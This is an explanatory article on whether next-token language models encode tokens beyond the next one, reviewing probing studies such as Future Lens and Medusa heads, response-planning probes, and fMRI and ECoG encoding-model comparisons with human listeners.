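# Do next-token language models encode words further ahead, and what do brain recordings suggest about it?

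## How a next-token model works and how its states are compared with the brain

A next-token language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to each item that could come next. GPT-2, GPT-J and the models underneath assistants such as ChatGPT all began as models of this kind. Their training scores them only on the next item, yet researchers can partly recover items further ahead from the numbers the models compute along the way. Neuroscientists have compared the same numbers with recordings of people listening to stories, and some concluded that the human brain predicts several words ahead. How strongly the evidence supports either finding depends on what a model computes at each step and on how researchers get from those numbers to a claim about prediction.

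### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The items are tokens, drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) searched for traces of later tokens in GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. Many tokens are whole words, such as "sense". Others are punctuation marks, numbers or fragments like "itability". So three tokens can be fewer than three words, which matters because studies of models usually count tokens, while studies of brains usually count words.

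Pal and colleagues use the example "Madison Square Garden is located in". GPT-J's top choice for the next token is "New", followed by "York" and then "City". A token's offset is how far it is after the current token, counted in tokens. If the current token is "in", "New" has offset 1, "York" offset 2 and "City" offset 3.

GPT-J is a transformer, the architecture that still dominates according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. A transformer turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers in GPT-J) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). Each layer adds something to the vector and keeps what was there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

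$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position on its own. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Attention in GPT models does not use later tokens, so the state at "in" can contain information about "Madison" and "Garden" but is not computed from any token to its right. After the last layer, a component called the decoder converts the state at "in" into 50,400 probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary.

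### One token at a time

Training runs on existing text. At every position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and computes a loss:

$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

If the model gave "New" a probability of 0.5, the loss at "in" is 0.69; at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11. The program then nudges all the model's weights so as to lower the sum of these losses over all positions. The loss at "in" contains no term for "York". (Companies train their assistants further after this stage, often with rewards for whole answers, so a result about pure next-token training need not carry over to them.)

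A next-token model generates text one token at a time. Given a text that mentions Madison Square Garden and ends with "in", the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks "New" and appends it. The model then runs again on the longer text to get "York", and again to get "City". Because "Madison Square Garden" is still in the text at every run, the model could wait until "New" is in place to work out "York", and the state at "in" could in principle hold only enough information to favour "New". Working out "York" earlier might even be wasted computation, because many systems pick the next token at random in proportion to its probability, and could pick "Manhattan" even when "New" was more likely.

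That argument is about what the procedure requires, but it is incomplete because the next token sometimes depends on a later one. A writer choosing between "a" and "an" needs some idea of the word that follows, and a model may need the same to predict the article well.

### Reading a state with a probe

To find out what a state holds, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that tries to read some property from hidden states. The usual choice is linear:

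$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are the weights that the researchers fit, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, for instance into probabilities. In one of their tests Pal and colleagues collected states at 100,000 tokens, paired each with GPT-J's own prediction some tokens later, and fitted a linear map from the one to the other. They did this separately for every layer and for four distances, and tested the maps on 1,000 other tokens. A map from 4,096 numbers to 50,400 tokens has about 206 million weights, far more than there were examples, so even a linear probe can memorise a good deal. Its score on the examples it learned from is worth very little.

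Testing probes on new data solves part of this problem. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a further check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who also trained probes on a control task with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, while more complex probes often had high accuracy but low selectivity, a sign that the probe itself had learned the task.

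A probe that passes these tests shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because researchers train the probe after the model is finished and nothing connects the probe's weights to what the model's later layers do. Barez and colleagues note that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In one experiment that Belinkov describes, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used probes to find properties such as parts of speech in a model's states and then projected those properties out. A probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably predict how much removing the property harmed the model's word predictions. But when Mario Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted states along the direction that a probe for subject-verb agreement had found, the model got better at agreement. So some of what probes find does affect the model's output, but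 a probe's accuracy is not enough to identify which part.

Hidden states can contain information that the model does not use, and the clearest case is when the model answers a question wrongly. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists properties beyond the next-token prediction that probes have recovered from hidden states, including the correct answer to a question that the model went on to get wrong.

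Negative results can also mislead. A probe may fail to find information because it is too simple, and a model may perform just as well after researchers delete some information because the network holds a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

"York" adds a difficulty of its own. The state at "in" must favour "New", and "York" very often follows "New" in English. A probe can score on "York" by picking up "New" and nothing else. Three questions about later words therefore need separate answers:

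- Is the information present? Can anyone recover "York" from the state at "in", and do so better than by guessing from "New"?
- Why is it there? Training may have shaped the state at "in" for the sake of later positions, which researchers call pre-caching, or features that serve to predict "New" may happen to help with "York" as well, in which case they are breadcrumbs. Telling these apart takes a change to the training.
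- Does the model use it as a plan? If so, altering what the state holds about "York" should change whether the model outputs "York", or change the words leading up to it. Only an intervention on the states can test that.

### Recording a listener's brain

The brain studies rely on three kinds of recording, and for questions about prediction the main difference between them is speed.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which changes the local magnetic signal, and the scanner measures this change in thousands of small volumes called voxels. fMRI locates activity to within millimetres, but the blood response lags by about 4 to 8 seconds, according to *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026). The main fMRI study of how far ahead the brain predicts is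 *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023). Its scans were 1.5 seconds apart and its stories averaged 2.54 words per second, so each scan spans nearly four words. The response to each word also spreads over several scans.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to measure the weak magnetic fields produced by neurons' electrical currents, with millisecond timing. It locates activity less precisely than fMRI and largely misses deep structures and currents that point straight towards the skull.

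Electrocorticography (ECoG) is the most direct of the three methods. Surgeons lay electrodes on the exposed surface of the brain, typically in epilepsy patients awaiting an operation, and the electrodes record voltage with sub-millisecond timing and little noise. The recordings come only from patients, and only from the patches of cortex that clinicians needed to cover. A public dataset by Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), *The "Podcast" ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*, contains recordings from nine people and 1,330 electrodes during a 30-minute podcast. By comparison, Caucheteux and colleagues had fMRI recordings from 304 people.

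*Converging Evidence From Electrocorticography and BOLD fMRI for a Sharp Functional Boundary* illustrates how much timing detail fMRI loses. In a speech area of the cortex, ECoG activity rose within 100 milliseconds of the start of speech and peaked at about 200. To compare the two methods, the researchers blurred the ECoG signal with a standard curve for the blood response and reduced it from one value per millisecond to one per 1.5 seconds. That step removes any difference between activity just before a word and activity just after it. This is a serious loss for a study of prediction, which depends on knowing whether the activity came before the word.

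### Fitting an encoding model

An encoding model predicts a brain signal from features of what the person heard. A decoding model does the reverse. The features an encoding model uses can be anything computed from the stimulus. Hidden states have become a popular choice because they are good predictors of brain activity in people hearing the same text, as *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports.

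To compare GPT-2 with brain recordings, Caucheteux and colleagues gave the 12-layer model the transcript of each story and took the hidden states at layer 8, which are 768 numbers per word. They added up the vectors of all words that fell within the same scan, which gave one vector per scan. Because the blood response is slow, they entered each summed vector at six delays, from 0 to 9 seconds, and used the regression to determine which delays fit.

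Six delays of 768 numbers make 4,608 inputs. The average participant listened for 26 minutes, which at one scan per 1.5 seconds is about 1,040 scans. With more inputs than scans, ordinary regression can reproduce the data perfectly and learn nothing. Ridge regression guards against this by charging for large weights. It picks the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

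where $Y$ is the measured signal, $X$ holds the features and $\lambda$ sets the price. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary regression, and a large $\lambda$ pushes all the weights towards zero. For each voxel the researchers chose $\lambda$ from ten values between 0.1 and 100 million, using training data only. They also compressed the features to 20 components beforehand to save computation, which slightly lowered the scores.

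They then split each recording into five contiguous stretches and predicted each one from a model fitted on the other four. The blood signal changes slowly, so neighbouring scans resemble each other and a random split would leak information about the test scans into the fitting data. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured signal on the stretch left out, averaged over the five. Other groups use similar methods. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) uses four delays and fits on eight scanning runs to predict the ninth, and *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) defines its brain score in the same way for whole regions.

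Brain scores are small. The highest that Caucheteux and colleagues report for GPT-2 is 0.23, in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain that is active in speech comprehension. Squaring that score gives the share of variance explained, about 5%. But much of an fMRI signal is noise that no model could predict, so the researchers estimated a ceiling by predicting each person's signal from the average of everyone else who had heard the same story. The score of 0.23 is about 60% of that ceiling.

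A good brain score supports much the same conclusion as a good probe. According to Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, it means that some information in the features is also present in the brain activity. The score does not identify that information, which may be as uninteresting as the rate at which words arrive. Word rate predicts part of the signal in language areas, and it can be worked out from almost any set of word-by-word features.

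The brain studies also address a fourth question, whether the listener's brain represents words that the person has not yet heard. Without changing GPT-2, Caucheteux and colleagues added the hidden states of upcoming words, a forecast window, to the regression's inputs and checked whether the brain score rose. For someone who has just heard "Madison Square Garden is located in", that means adding the state that GPT-2 computed once it had "York" as input. A higher score would be evidence about the listener's brain, but not about whether GPT-2's state at "in" contained anything about "York".

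## Reading later tokens from a single hidden state

In 2023, Pal and colleagues asked whether GPT-J's hidden state at "in" contains anything about "York". They knew of no earlier attempt to decode tokens beyond the next one from a single state. GPT-J is now a small, old model, so their percentages are only of historical interest, but later studies still use versions of their methods and are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

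### Four ways to read one state

Each of their four methods uses a single vector, the hidden state at one token after one layer, to try to reproduce GPT-J's own predictions at offsets 1 to 4. The simplest is the linear map to output probabilities described above. Given the state at "in", the map for offset 2 should give "York" the highest probability.

Another linear map aims at a hidden state instead of a token:

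$$\hat h^{28}_{t+1} = A\,h^{\ell}_{t} + b.$$

This method is fitted to predict the state that GPT-J will compute at "New" after layer 28, its last, from the state at "in" after layer $\ell$. GPT-J's own decoder then converts the predicted state into probabilities, and "York" should have the highest. Because the method reuses the decoder, the researchers had to fit about 17 million weights instead of 206 million.

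The other two methods use GPT-J itself to read the state. The researchers ran GPT-J on "Madison Square Garden is located in" and saved the state at "in" after a given layer, such as layer 14. Then they ran it on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", replaced the state at the last token after layer 14 with the saved one, and let the remaining 14 layers run. The prompt doesn't mention New York, so if the output is "New", the information came from the saved state. For offset 2, they appended "New" to the prompt, replaced the same state again, and checked whether the next prediction was "York". For offset 3, they appended "New York".

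A hand-written prompt may fail because it is a poor prompt, and the researchers tried only four, so they also trained one. The learned prompt consists of ten vectors that take the place of ordinary token vectors. Training adjusted only these vectors, leaving GPT-J unchanged, to bring the predictions after the transplant as close as possible to those in the original text. This requires 40,960 trained numbers per layer, a tiny fraction of what either linear map needs. The researchers used prompts trained for offset 2, which also worked at the other offsets, whereas prompts trained for other offsets did badly at offset 2.

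### Accuracy on GPT-J

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test positions where the decoded token matched GPT-J's top prediction, using the best layer for each method.

| Method | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 | Offset 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map to output probabilities | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to a final-layer state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
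| Transplant into a learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The scores at offset 1 are expected, since GPT-J computes its next-token prediction from that same state. At offset 2, the learned prompt recovered the right token almost half the time, and the linear maps did so a little more than a quarter of the time. Pal and colleagues also measured the surprisal of each decoded token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability GPT-J itself gave it. At offset 2, surprisal averaged 4.5 for the learned prompt and 14 to 15 for the linear maps, so many of the linear maps' wrong guesses were tokens to which GPT-J gave almost no probability.

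The researchers drew their training and test positions only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Text is more predictable in such places, and the later tokens are probably easier to predict too. Accuracy on unselected text could well be lower than these figures.

Within the selection, the results depended heavily on how sure GPT-J was of its next token. For the learned prompt at offset 2, accuracy by confidence was:

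| GPT-J's confidence in the next token | Accuracy at offset 2 |
| --- | --- |
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

So the average of 48.4% mixes positions where the following token can almost always be read from the state with positions where it rarely can. High confidence is typical of set phrases and boilerplate, where one token determines the next several, although the researchers did not break down the confident cases by kind of text.

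The learned prompt worked best on states from the middle of the network, around layer 14 of 28, whereas accuracy at offset 1 was highest at the last layer. Pal and colleagues took the middle-layer peak as a sign that GPT-J encodes later tokens in its middle layers. The rise towards the middle supports that, but the fall afterwards is weaker evidence because the method itself would produce one. Attention in each layer reads the states from the layer below, so a state inserted after layer 14 is available to 14 more layers of attention when the model processes "New". A state inserted after layer 28 cannot affect any later position because no layers remain, so the method would fail there even if the state fully encoded "York".

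The researchers used the learned prompt to build a tool, also called Future Lens, which shows the four tokens decoded from each state in a grid of layers and positions. On "Marty McFly from", the early-layer states at "from" decode to places such as Australia and Boston. "Back to the" appears from about layer 17, and "Back to the Future" appears at layer 25. At layer 28 the first decoded token is still "Back", but the rest of the title is gone, as one would expect if the last layer's state cannot influence later positions. On the project's web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023), the researchers wrote that GPT-J, on reaching "from", "already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future". This goes beyond the evidence, which shows that GPT-J can produce the title from that state with the help of a trained prompt and the rest of the network. Testing whether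 the model relies on that information when it writes would require interventions on ordinary generation.

### How "New" can reveal "York"

A linear probe needs no cleverness to get "York" out of a state that holds only "New". GPT-J's decoder has a row of weights that responds to "New" in a state, and a probe for offset 2 can use the same weights in its row for "York". More generally, a reader that gets only next-token probabilities out of a state $h$ can compute

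$$p(x_{t+2}=y) = \sum_x p(x_{t+1}=x \mid h)\,P(y \mid x),$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is how often $y$ follows $x$ in ordinary text. If the state gives "New" a probability of 0.9, and "York" follows "New" half the time (an invented figure), the reader gives "York" at least 0.45 without any trace of "York" in the state.

To see how often such guessing is right, Pal and colleagues built a bigram model, a table of which token most often follows each token, from 900,000 documents. At offset 2, it was right for 20.1% of the 1,000 test positions, and the better linear map was right for 29.2%. The sampling error on each percentage is about 1.5 points, so the nine-point gap is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for 29.2% being the best result from 28 layers.

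Pal and colleagues do not say whether the table looks up the token after the next token or the token after the current one, and the gap means something different in each case. If the table starts from the next token, "New", then 20.1% is what can be achieved by knowing only that token, and the linear map has found something more in the state. If it starts from the current token, "in", the baseline is too easy to beat, since the state contains the next token at every test position.

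A probe that clearly beats the stronger baseline may still not have detected "York" in the hidden state. For example, "Princeton University is located in" continues with "New" and then "Jersey". A probe that could read only "New" from the state would predict "York" for both sentences. If it can also read a trace of the subject, that is enough to get both right, because it can learn that Princeton and "New" together point to "Jersey". The state must carry some information about the subject anyway for the model to predict "New".

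The prompt methods also have an advantage that makes their scores hard to compare with the others. They have "New" in the input when they predict "York", and the three preceding tokens when they predict the token at offset 4. The linear maps get only one vector. This probably explains why the fixed prompt gets better with distance, from 20.8% at offset 2 to 36.5% at offset 4, while the linear maps get worse. It would be strange for a hidden state to contain more information about a token four steps away than about one two steps away, but GPT-J should predict better with three correct tokens in front of it than with one. At offset 2, where the fixed prompt has only "New" to help it, it does no better than the bigram table.

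Pal and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to append the same tokens to the prompt without transplanting any state, and their bigram baseline covers only offset 2. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the 46.9% at offset 4 comes from the state at "in". The learned prompt's 48.4% at offset 2 is better supported, since it is well over twice the bigram score and more than twice the fixed prompt's score with the same token available.

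The learned prompt also differs from a linear readout because it passes the state through GPT-J's upper layers, which have learned what follows "New" in a passage about Manhattan. Pal and colleagues suggest that a linear map cannot easily reach information about how to complete a long word, and that GPT-J's own weights make it accessible. But then some of the computation that produces "York" happens after the transplant. A high score shows that the state contains enough for GPT-J to work out the later token once it has "New", though GPT-J may not have worked it out yet at "in".

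### Probes on current models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, repeated the linear version of the test on three open model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection that Pal and colleagues also used, and let each model continue them. For every layer, they trained probes on 1,000 of the passages to predict the token the model would produce a given number of steps later, and tested them on the other 200. They counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five guesses.

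Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At offset 8 it was no better than a unigram baseline, which ignores the state and always guesses the most common tokens, and this held at every layer of the largest model in each family. Ma and Rui wanted this result as a contrast for a second experiment on rhyming couplets, where the last word of the second line comes about eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break recovered that word far better than the offset-8 probes did on ordinary text. Rhyme is a special case, though, because the first line restricts the last word of the second. If the first line ends in "fright", the state at the line break may hold the sound of "fright" because attention has just copied it there. Ma and Rui point this out, and went on to test by intervention which models use the information.

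On ordinary text, the probes were compared with a unigram baseline, which is weaker than a bigram one, so those that beat it at short offsets may be decoding only the next token and guessing what usually follows it, as in the "New York" case. Gemma-3-27B has states of 5,376 numbers and a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, so each probe had 1.4 billion weights, fitted on what must have been roughly 100,000 tokens. With so little data per weight, a failure at offset 8 may come from the probe rather than from a lack of information in the hidden state. The probes also tested only for exact tokens, and not for the general subject of the next paragraph, which is easier to find.

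A model trained only on next-token prediction leaves out information about later tokens that a model of the same size could hold. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, some on next-token prediction alone and others with an additional objective involving several later tokens. They fitted linear probes to the last hidden state, using up to two million positions per offset. The probes generally predicted later tokens better from the models with the additional objective, though those models were often somewhat worse at next-token prediction.

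### Words made of several tokens

These studies measure offsets in tokens, so some of the apparent foresight may be just word completion. In Pal and colleagues' test set, 18.1% of the tokens at offset 2 were lowercase fragments with no space before them, such as "itability". These fragments continue the word that the token at offset 1 belongs to. Another 17.3% of the tokens at offset 2 were punctuation.

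Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied how models process such groups of tokens in their input. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east. The researchers used 428,000 tokens from the Pile to train linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, one for each layer and each of five offsets: the next token, the current token and the three tokens before it.

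On ordinary text, the probes for the next token got better from layer to layer, while those for the current and previous tokens slowly got worse. On the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes suddenly lost the ability to identify the current and previous tokens within the first few layers. For example, information about both "Star" and "Wars" faded from the state at "Wars" in "Star Wars". The first and middle tokens of names did not show this drop, which is evidence against the idea that the probes had seen too few names in training.

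Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They think that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole item, so that over training it builds up an implicit vocabulary of words, names and phrases on top of its official list of tokens. To extract that vocabulary they measured how much probability the right token lost between layer 1 and layer 9:

$$\delta(t,i) = p^{(1)}_i(x_{t+i} \mid h^{1}_t) - p^{(9)}_i(x_{t+i} \mid h^{9}_t),$$

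where $p^{(\ell)}_i$ is the output of the layer-$\ell$ probe for offset $i$. A stretch of text scores high if its last token loses track of itself and if its tokens lose track of one another, and it scores lower if they also lose track of tokens outside the stretch. On 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences this method picked out for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of all such words and names in the articles, and for Llama-3-8b only 5% of the sequences were of this kind. The erasure itself is well documented for two models. The vocabulary is a preliminary result, and a linear probe that loses a token may only show that the information has moved into a form the probe cannot read.

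If models also write in such units, a state that predicts "New" might really be predicting "New York City" as one item, and the later tokens would come with the first without being predicted separately. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier work that found late-layer neurons that seem to turn items back into tokens, for instance by promoting "rag" after "st" on the way to "straggler". Their own probes go only one token ahead, so they do not test this idea. One result from GPT-J suggests that names alone do not explain why later tokens can be read from a single state. When Pal and colleagues scored the learned prompt on multi-token names only, it got 44%, 42% and 37% at offsets 2, 3 and 4, about the same as or a little worse than on everything else.

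### Extra output heads

Reading several tokens from one hidden state could make text generation faster. A next-token model normally needs one full run per token, and most of the time goes into moving its weights in and out of memory. If a method that takes little compute could draft the next few tokens, the model could check the draft in a single run. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, one run on "located in New York City" gives the same predictions after "in", "New" and "York" as three separate runs. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check, then starts a new draft.

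Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, got the draft from the model's own last hidden state. They attached up to five extra output heads, each a small network that predicts the token at its own offset. Medusa is history too by now, though researchers still use it as a point of comparison. The head for offset $k+1$ computes

$$p^{(k)}_t = \text{softmax}\Big(W^{(k)}_2\big(\text{SiLU}(W^{(k)}_1 h_t) + h_t\big)\Big),$$

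where SiLU is a simple nonlinear function. At the start, $W_2$ is a copy of the model's decoder and $W_1$ is zero, so every head begins by predicting the next token and learns from there to predict a later one. A head is in effect a slightly nonlinear probe.

In one version, Cai and colleagues froze the model and trained only the heads, so the results are evidence about what an ordinary next-token model already encodes. Training the heads for Vicuna-7B, a chat model, took about five hours on one graphics processor. Heads with larger offsets had higher loss, much as probe accuracy falls with distance. With these heads, the frozen model generated text 2.18 times as fast as normal. In another version, the researchers trained the heads and the model together, which raised the speed-up to 2.83. That training also changed the hidden states, so the larger speed-up isn't evidence about an ordinary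 next-token model.

Medusa's speedup is a loose measure of what a hidden state contains. Much of the gain came from submitting many candidate drafts at once, built from several top guesses of each head. With a single draft, the frozen version was only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. Cai and colleagues also relaxed the check, so that a drafted token could pass if the model gave it a reasonably high probability, even if it was not the top choice. The gain also varied with the kind of text. The jointly trained version sped up coding 3.29 times and information extraction, where much of the answer is already in the prompt, 3.62 times, both well above its average.

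The acceptance rate, the share of drafted tokens that pass the check, is a more direct measure. In *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction*, Anand, Parwani and Cao (2026) ran Medusa heads on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with drafts of six tokens and a strict check that leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. The acceptance rate was 33% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and 22% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

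Those percentages understate how good the individual guesses are, because one failure discards everything after it. If each token had the same chance $a$ of passing once all earlier ones had passed, the expected number of accepted tokens in a draft of six would be $a + a^2 + \dots + a^6$. Two accepted tokens correspond to an $a$ of about 0.69, and the competition result to about 0.58. The rate also depends on the length of the draft. When Anand and colleagues used a small controller to shorten drafts where it predicted failures, acceptance rose to 48% and 46%, although the number of tokens gained per run hardly changed and the states were no more informative than before. Because acceptance depends on draft length, these figures shouldn't be compared directly with the 62.0% that *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports for Medusa heads on GSM8K with the much smaller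 Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, or with its average of 57.2% over six tasks.

Separate heads each predict the token at their own offset without access to the others' predictions. If the text could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the head for the next token may predict "Los" while the head for the one after predicts "York". Anand and colleagues prove that heads can assign exactly the right probabilities at every offset and still produce drafts that fail most of the time.

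Many newer systems avoid this by chaining the heads, so that each one builds on the one before, as *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes. In the version DeepSeek trained into its V3 model, each additional module also receives the token before the one it predicts, as Czinczoll and colleagues explain. A module that predicts "York" therefore has "New" as an input, as Pal and colleagues' prompts do. Chaining improves the drafts, but the acceptance rates of chained heads don't measure what the state at "in" contains by itself.

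## How far ahead the readable information extends

Ma and Rui's probes, which failed by offset 8 on ordinary text, tested only for exact tokens. A hidden state that doesn't encode the eighth token ahead might still encode the topic of the next paragraph or the rough length of the whole answer. Since 2025, several groups have looked for this broader information, or for exact items in artificial tasks. Their estimates of how far ahead one can read range from one token to an entire answer.

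### Broad properties of the coming text

The longest reach comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes on hidden states from the prompt, before the model had produced any of its answer, to predict six properties of that answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
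- the option it would pick in a multiple-choice question after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The experiments used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned one. The models always chose their most probable next token, so each prompt had only one answer to predict. The probes were networks with one hidden layer, which are a little more flexible than linear probes. They needed no more than 128 hidden units for any of the six properties. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the instruction-tuned models and more weakly for the base models. On the other four properties, the probes clearly beat random guessing for both versions. Probes trained on one set of maths problems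 also worked on another set, though less accurately, and the same was true of the other tasks.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because the prompt alone contains a good deal of information about the answer. A hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one, so a probe can predict the number of steps from a state that encodes the problem's difficulty. The model would need that information about the question even if it worked out each step only on reaching it. A fair comparison would use a predictor that sees only the text of the prompt. Dong and colleagues instead compared the probes with the models' own estimates of answer length, made before answering. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length, and most of the instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. Probes can therefore read information that the models report poorly, but this result doesn't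 show whether that information is a plan for the answer or only a representation of the question.

Dong and colleagues also applied the trained probes for the animal and for correctness at regular intervals during the answer. Accuracy began high, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They take this as a sign that models outline the answer, then concentrate on local wording, then return to the overall aim. A more mundane explanation is that states in the middle of a sentence hold the same information in a form the probes did not learn to read.

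Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, repeated the animal experiment and then tested whether the probed information had any effect. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the stories with the four most common animals and trained probes to predict the animal from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. The probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama-3-8B at every layer but the first, around 0.6 on two of the Qwen-3 models, and below 0.5 on other Qwen-3 models. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.

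If that state determines which animal appears, replacing it with the state from another prompt should produce that prompt's animal. Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the states at the first prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from the second. The model then wrote the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. They also point out that the words before the animal do little to prepare for it. One example describes a small, curious fox, but many other animals could be small and curious.

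This is a serious objection to calling the probe result planning, but it is not conclusive, because the swap replaced only one position. The model could still attend to the story's first sentence, and if the information that favours a fox is spread over that sentence, replacing the last state would not remove it. Hanna and Ameisen allow for something similar when they note that an intervention would have to reach every relevant feature. Most likely, the probe picked up features of the story that make a fox a probable choice, and the model uses the story again when it reaches the noun.

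*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a paragraph can be decoded from the model's states at the paragraph break just before it, using about a million texts generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One decoder copies those states into the same model running on a blank prompt and lets it continue writing, much like the transplants into a fixed prompt in Future Lens. The other is a linear map from the states to a vector of 1,024 numbers that summarises a paragraph, which a separate system called SONAR turns back into text.

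The researchers scored each decoded paragraph by its similarity to the real one, using vectors from a text-embedding model. The transplant scored 0.43 on average and the linear map 0.55. A blank prompt with no transplant scored 0.20, and writing the paragraph again with the full context scored 0.82. When the model was given only the first five tokens of the real paragraph, it scored 0.50. By this measure, the state at the break is about as informative as the next five tokens. It may not contain those tokens, because the opening words of a paragraph often reveal its subject, and the subject accounts for much of the similarity.

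Grades from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, support this. The linear map produced a paragraph whose subject was at least related to the original's 76% of the time, against 43% for the transplant, 51% with ten tokens revealed and 4% for the blank prompt. But only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs and 15% of the transplant's shared details and some supporting facts with the original, compared with 79% of paragraphs regenerated in full context.

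Even the match in subject is weaker evidence than it looks, because the blank prompt used for comparison contains no information about the document. Consecutive paragraphs usually share a subject, so a state that encoded only the subject so far would often match the next paragraph too. In another experiment that addresses this, the group had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture, and decoded the states around the break. Over 20 pairs, similarity to the second subject averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The state at the break therefore does contain information about the coming paragraph that the previous one did not supply. The model most likely retrieves it from the instructions by attention at that point.

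Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that Gemma is fairly myopic and determines the content of the next paragraph only when it reaches it. The jump in score at the paragraph break supports this, but the low score before the break is weaker evidence. Their decoder lets the model continue writing from the copied state, and a state from the middle of a paragraph on blockchain should lead to more text about blockchain, whether or not it also contains the next subject.

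Attempts to recover outlines of whole documents had little success. From the state at the end of the instructions, a linear map recovered an outline that matched the document's subject at least moderately 54% of the time, and its details even minimally only 24% of the time. The match in subject is unsurprising because the instructions already included the title, topics and approximate length of the text.

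### Exact items in artificial tasks

Artificial tasks let researchers control how far apart related items are. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small next-token models from scratch on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. They avoided probes for their main results because a probe's score depends on how hard the target is to predict as well as on what the state contains. A probe can perfectly predict a target that never changes, even though such a target shares no information with the state.

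Their method instead compresses states into a small set of codes. One network compresses everything the model computes on the prompt, in all layers but the last, into one of 256 codes. Another compresses the last-layer state at each later position, which determines the token written there, into one of 64. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information,

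$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero when the codes are independent and grows as one code narrows down the other. They divide each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the results compare offsets with one another and give no absolute amount.

In the easier path-finding task, the compression turns about 590,000 numbers into one of 256 codes and loses most of the detail. In tests on constructed data with known mutual information, the method still put the cases in the right order.

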